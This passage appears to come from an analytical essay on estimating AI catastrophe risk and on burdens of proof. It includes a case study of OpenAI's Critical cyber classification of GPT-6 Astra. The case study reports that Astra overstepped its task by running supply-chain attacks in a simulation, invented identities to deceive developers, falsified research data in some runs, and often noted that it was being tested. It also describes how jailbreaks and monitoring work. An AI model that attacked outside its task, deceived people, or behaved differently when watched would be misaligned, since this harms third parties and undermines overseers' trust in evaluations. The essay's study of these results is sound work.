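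AI is harder to assess because the method assumes that analysts can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They can do this reasonably well for a reactor, but not for a general-purpose system whose surroundings keep changing. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation that replaces exact probabilities with broad bands and records the assumptions behind each band. They also say that experts have not agreed on the best method, although the European Union's code of practice requires developers to use the "state of the art".

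The workshop compared two leading proposals. Scenario-based estimation follows particular stories from a hazard to a harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they depend on each other, which analysts can update with benchmark scores, the results of simulated attacks and real incidents. For instance, if a model can detect when it is being tested, an audit is less likely to find its faults, and the company is more likely to release it with few safeguards. A calculation that treated these two events as independent would underestimate the danger. However, a Bayesian network needs a probability for every combination of circumstances, and experts find it hard to estimate these well.

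A model of either kind omits whatever the people who built it failed to imagine. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Its procedure is meant to move events out of the last group. One team writes detailed accounts of how disasters might unfold. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process begins again.

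The idea is based on an existing practice. In 2024 the American government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium. The programme specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind direction, so the insurers could work out which of their customers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time $t$:

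$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of disasters by time $t$ and $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th disaster, both of which are random. An analyst who used only past disasters would underestimate the total loss by leaving out every kind that has not happened yet. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to temper exaggerated fears, because underwriters can assign a low probability to an implausible story once somebody has spelled it out.

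This approach suits disasters that a society could survive and pay for. It suits extinction less well, because extinction could happen only once and would leave no insurer to pay claims. For AI, underwriters also have no comparable record of losses to check their judgement against. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

### What remains guesswork

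Tests and incidents can replace guesses in some of the steps. AISI's cyber ranges help to show whether an agent could break into a network, and exercises with planted faults help to show whether an audit would catch a dangerous model. For a biological attack, suppose that the expected number of disasters per year is

$$a \times s \times u \times d,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the chance that an attempt would succeed without AI, $u$ the factor by which AI changes that chance, and $d$ the probability that a successful attack would grow into a disaster for civilisation. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices bears on $u$, and the upper end of its interval for a typical laboratory task was about 3.5 times the lower end.

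Suppose experts agree on $a$, but their estimates of $s$ differ by a factor of 10 and their estimates of $d$ by a factor of 100. The highest answer is then about 3,500 times the lowest. A perfect measurement of $u$ would reduce this ratio to 1,000, which is still far too large for most decisions. More laboratory trials would improve the estimate only slightly, because most of the disagreement is about what happens outside the laboratory.

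How analysts combine the steps in an estimate can matter as much as the steps themselves. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates divided the risk into steps and estimated the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent. The essay argued that averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Commenters on it disagreed about which kind of average to use.

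An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose disaster requires three steps, and half the experts give each step a probability of 0.9 while the other half give each 0.1. Three reasonable-looking methods then give very different answers:

| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of the opinions on each step, then multiply | 2.7% |
| Take the ordinary average of the opinions on each step, then multiply | 12.5% |
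| Multiply each expert's own three numbers, then take the ordinary average | 36.5% |

The last method gives the highest answer because it keeps each expert's opinions together, so the worried half contributes a risk of 73 per cent. Similarly, people in the 2022 tournament who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for disease and nuclear war. An analyst cannot determine which of these methods to use by testing an AI system.

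Splitting the risk therefore removes some of the guesswork and moves the rest into the later steps, the list of scenarios and the method of combining them. But it shows where people disagree, which a single number does not. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. If two people agree about what AI systems can do but not about how well societies cope with shocks, they could learn more from studying past shocks than from testing another model.

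## Acting without proof: OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra

A developer has to decide what to do with a particular model even when nobody can reliably estimate the wider risk. In August 2026, early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. OpenAI restricted its own work on the model before establishing whether it could.

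### The Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI's ability to improve itself. The harm that OpenAI has in mind is an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level makes existing routes to such harm significantly easier, while a model at the Critical level opens a new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can do either of these things:

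- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. The attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, was another reason for these delays.

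OpenAI applied the Critical classification on 1 September and set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

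This is strong evidence of capability, but it covers only one browser and one operating system, and the first condition requires "many" critical systems. AISI's results on the Zero Energy network, published three months later, are relevant to the second condition. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. The network had no active defenders, but the result still supports the classification, which OpenAI had made on less evidence.

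### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

No test can strictly rule out a capability, and OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. "Cannot rule out", taken literally, would therefore apply to every model. OpenAI must have meant that Critical capability had become likely enough to act on, but it did not say how likely.

The framework's commitments at this stage are modest. OpenAI must start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and must treat a model it expects to become Critical with "extreme caution". The strongest commitment applies once a model has reached Critical, when OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees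 them.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large training run, and four days after that it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI says that new safety requirements were in place before the restart, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were adequate.

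Even so, the August announcement shifted the burden of proof. Normally, someone who wants to stop a project has to give a reason, but after 7 August a team that wanted to use Astra had to show that its work met the new rules. OpenAI's monitoring follows the same principle. If a monitor raises an alert of the highest priority, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

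### The release and the simulated attacks

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In a test with prompts designed to get round its safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with five tries would have about a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Separate software that blocks harmful requests should make the real figure lower.

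OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a honeypot test based on the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into systems outside its task in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

AISI ran a different test on a pre-release version of Astra and published its findings on 28 September. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available and earlier attempts had failed. Nobody asked the model to attack outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs Astra still completed a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people will use. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. In some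 runs Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers. OpenAI's safeguards against such activity were switched off, and the model could not reach any real system.

The two tests therefore ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, although both were meant to show whether a model stays within its task. OpenAI had built its honeypot around a failure it already knew about, and Astra's good result there did not carry over to a test with a different temptation.

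The rate of attacks also depended on the instructions, and clearer ones cut it by a factor of about 30, though not to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at the release, gives earlier figures from AISI, which found attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they excluded it more explicitly. The higher figure of 29.2 per cent may come from a different version of the test.

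Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. It also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes they are, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before going outside their task.

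Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI therefore released the model without proof that it was safe, having first imposed restrictions without proof that it was dangerous.

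OpenAI later suspended the launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes this to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy, went on sale in mid-November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* quotes OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards and requires an extra security review for wider access.

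The NCSC also acted without proof. It doubted how far the Zero Energy result applied to real organisations, but still urged them to take offline any old systems they could not protect properly. This advice is sensible even if the threat from AI turns out to be smaller than feared, because the same measures protect against human attackers.

### Declare the assumptions, justify them or stop

The burden of proof determines whether work continues while the evidence is inconclusive. Work stops if the developer has to show that it is safe enough, but continues if critics have to show that it is too dangerous.

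*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would place the burden of proof on developers. It argues that a claim of safety based on tests also relies on assumptions about the tests, so regulators should require developers to publish these assumptions and justify each one, leaving out anything that would be dangerous to reveal. Independent experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed too much danger, or if the developer could not justify the assumptions.

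Their list, which they do not claim is complete, has three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones. Three of the seven are versions of the first three, so the ten reduce to these:

| Assumption | Whether developers could justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps for human misuse of present models; much harder for systems acting alone |
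| A model that fails the test task would fail the dangerous task too | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for systems acting alone |
| Testers draw out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for systems acting alone |
| Precursor capabilities always come before dangerous ones | Not rigorously at present |
| The gap between them is long enough to catch the precursors | Not at present |
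| Testers track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts of future capabilities are accurate | Not without a record of success |

Classifying Astra as Critical required few of these assumptions, because OpenAI had seen the model succeed. Claiming that a model is harmless, or that the next one will be, requires many more. Astra's history gives some reason to doubt the fifth assumption. OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and reached Critical about seven months later. It had time to strengthen many safeguards, but was still revising its framework when Astra's results came in.

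The main difficulty with the proposal is that developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. Strictly applied, it would stop the development of advanced AI, including safe systems. People who want such a halt may see this as an advantage, but others can reasonably object that a rule presented as transparency would work as a ban. Requiring developers to declare their assumptions would still be useful without requiring them to justify those assumptions. For example, if OpenAI had to declare the assumption that good behaviour in its honeypot predicts good behaviour in other hacking tasks, AISI's result would be direct evidence against it.

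Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also puts the burden of proof on those who claim safety, because some failures would be irreversible. He argues that the evidence should be stronger when the possible failure is more severe and irreversible, and that it should be checked independently. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. He accepts that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system. The burden therefore has to be one that a developer could meet, since an impossible burden would also amount to a ban.

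### Evidence before restriction

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it. The dilemma is sharpest when capabilities improve suddenly, as they seem to have done with Astra.

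There are good reasons to require evidence before restricting a technology. Restrictions do harm of their own, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards for Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems. A defender who cannot use the model may leave open a flaw that an attacker finds by other means. Restrictions can also outlast the worry that led to them. Requiring evidence protects people from officials or companies that invoke a danger for their own purposes. And if restriction were justified whenever nobody could rule out a catastrophe, almost any technology could be restricted.

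Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that missing evidence should not excuse inaction. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies have a similar opportunity, since they control access to their models and much of the information about them. A company that does not look for a danger, or does not publish what it finds, could benefit from the resulting lack of evidence.

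They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These rules ease the dilemma because they are much less burdensome than a ban and are useful whichever side is right, but a government may still have to decide before the evidence arrives. Independent testing of Astra shows what such rules can achieve, because without AISI the public would have had mainly OpenAI's more reassuring honeypot result.

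### When an error can be undone

How much evidence a restriction needs depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $F$ be the cost of restricting a system that was in fact safe, and $M$ the cost of failing to restrict one that was dangerous. If the restriction would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when the probability of danger, $p$, satisfies

$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

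In this invented example, one unit is the cost of a two-week pause that turns out to be unnecessary:

| Restriction | Harm | $F$ | $M$ | Restrict if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | Serious but recoverable | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Two-week pause | Irreversible | 1 | 99,999 | 0.001% |
| Permanent ban | Serious but recoverable | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| Permanent ban | Irreversible | 999 | 99,999 | 1% |

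Restricting a system requires less evidence when the potential harm is irreversible, but more when the restriction itself is irreversible. A short pause can be reasonable on evidence that would be far too weak for a permanent ban, and developers can use the pause to gather more. But a pause is worthwhile only if it changes something. OpenAI used its two weeks to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. If it had only waited, the danger would have been the same afterwards.

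OpenAI's two-week pause in August belongs in the first row, because the harms its framework describes are terrible but civilisation could recover from them. The classification therefore does not show that Astra could end civilisation, and OpenAI did not need to show that to justify the pause. Justifying a permanent ban on systems like Astra would require an argument that they could cause irreversible harm, and the tests of Astra provide little evidence of that.

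Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. OpenAI can withdraw Astra or tighten its safeguards, though it could not undo an attack that had already happened. If it published the model's parameters, it could no longer withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards, so it would need much stronger evidence of safety than it needed for the restricted release in September.
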